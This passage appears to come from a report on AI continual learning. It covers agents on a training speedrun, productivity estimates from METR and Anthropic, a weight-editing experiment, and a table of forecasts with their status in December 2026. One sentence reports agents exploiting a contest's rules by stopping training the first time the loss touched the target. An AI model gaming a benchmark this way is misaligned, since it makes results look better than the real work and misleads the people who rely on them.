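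The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings. It found its best idea, a faster way to load data, by studying how long each training step took. Some changes exploited the rules, such as stopping the first time the loss touched the target. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra have appeared since, so agents may already be able to do more than these results show.

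Researchers who use AI report larger effects than agents achieve alone. METR cites surveys in which researchers estimated that AI made them two to four times as productive, along with warnings to treat those estimates cautiously. Anthropic said its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR argued that this implies individual researchers there became more than twice as productive. But Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Both can be true if labour accounts for half of progress, as Forethought assumes, because doubling researchers' productivity would then speed up progress only about 1.4-fold. A twofold acceleration would take a fourfold productivity gain.

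Hardly any of this evidence concerns data efficiency. The speedrun rewards shorter training time, regardless of how much text the model reads. One of Opus 4.8's changes cut the schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390, which may also have slightly reduced the amount of text used, but loading data faster doesn't reduce it. Code merged per day is even less relevant to data efficiency. A better test would give agents the same budget on the Slowrun, where the text is fixed and they could win only by getting the model to learn more from it.

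AI systems have also begun to edit other models' weights. The Rio Times describes a November experiment in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from a small edit suggests that the model already had much of the necessary ability and the edit made it usable. If so, the technique might fill some gaps with few examples, but it wouldn't teach a model a fact it had never encountered, such as the meaning of a supplier's letter code.

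### Forecasts and how they have fared

Several people have made public forecasts about models that learn on the job. Three came with a deadline at the end of 2026.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | August 2025 | Continual learning is less difficult than it seems | No deadline, so nobody can score it |
| Sholto Douglas | December 2025 | Solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Not met for weight updates, arguable for learning from context |
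| Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken | 2025 | By the end of 2026, an agent does a person's taxes from start to finish | Unsettled |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skills files and context prove good enough, clearly so within the year | Partly supported |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | The leading model's weights change daily by early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | 50% chance of flexible online learning by the end of 2028 | Not yet due |
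| Patel | June 2025 | 50% chance by 2032 that AI learns any office job as well as a person | Not yet due |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade to fix this and other weaknesses | Not yet due |

Ilya Sutskever shares Patel's concern, but Transformer gives no date from him. *Perspectives on continual learning* dates Amodei's remark to July rather than August, which does not affect the score.

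Douglas's prediction is hard to judge because he didn't say what would count as satisfying. If he meant a general model that keeps updating its weights without losing old skills, no public result shows one. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory raised $45 million to automate the retraining of models, which still can't learn from their mistakes unless engineers step in. Investors wouldn't need to fund that if the leading models already learned from their mistakes without engineers. If Douglas would accept learning through memory and the context window, the ARC-AGI-3 results make his prediction much more plausible. They support Mowshowitz's forecast for the same reason, though short games can't show that notes are good enough for a job that lasts months.

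The tax forecast came from a conversation Patel recounts. Patel himself gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes by 2028. Models now match people on OSWorld's short desktop tasks, but those scores can't show whether an agent would reliably complete the whole job, from finding the receipts to submitting the form.

Kokotajlo and Patel differ by four years mainly because Kokotajlo expects AI systems to speed up the research. In his reply to Patel, he says that once AI is better at programming than any person, an idea that seems to belong to 2032 could arrive later that same year. His date therefore depends on an acceleration that neither METR's tests nor Anthropic's figures show yet. Patel reasons from the pace of past progress. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models, but noted that the first GPT model had only just appeared seven years earlier. He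 also expects the chance of a breakthrough in any given year to fall after 2030, when developers can no longer increase computation so quickly.

A small survey found just as much disagreement. Of the seven AI safety researchers who answered the question in *Perspectives on continual learning*, five gave less than a 50% chance that agents of this kind would be widespread within three years. The highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. One researcher who said 40% would have said 65% for prototypes that worked but were too expensive or unreliable for wide use.

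Patel also thinks users will get a broken early version of continual learning well before one that learns as people do, because developers have strong reasons to release new abilities quickly. Composer's five-hour updates and Trajectory's weekly ones could be that early version, though both still depend on engineers to choose the signals and catch the mistakes.
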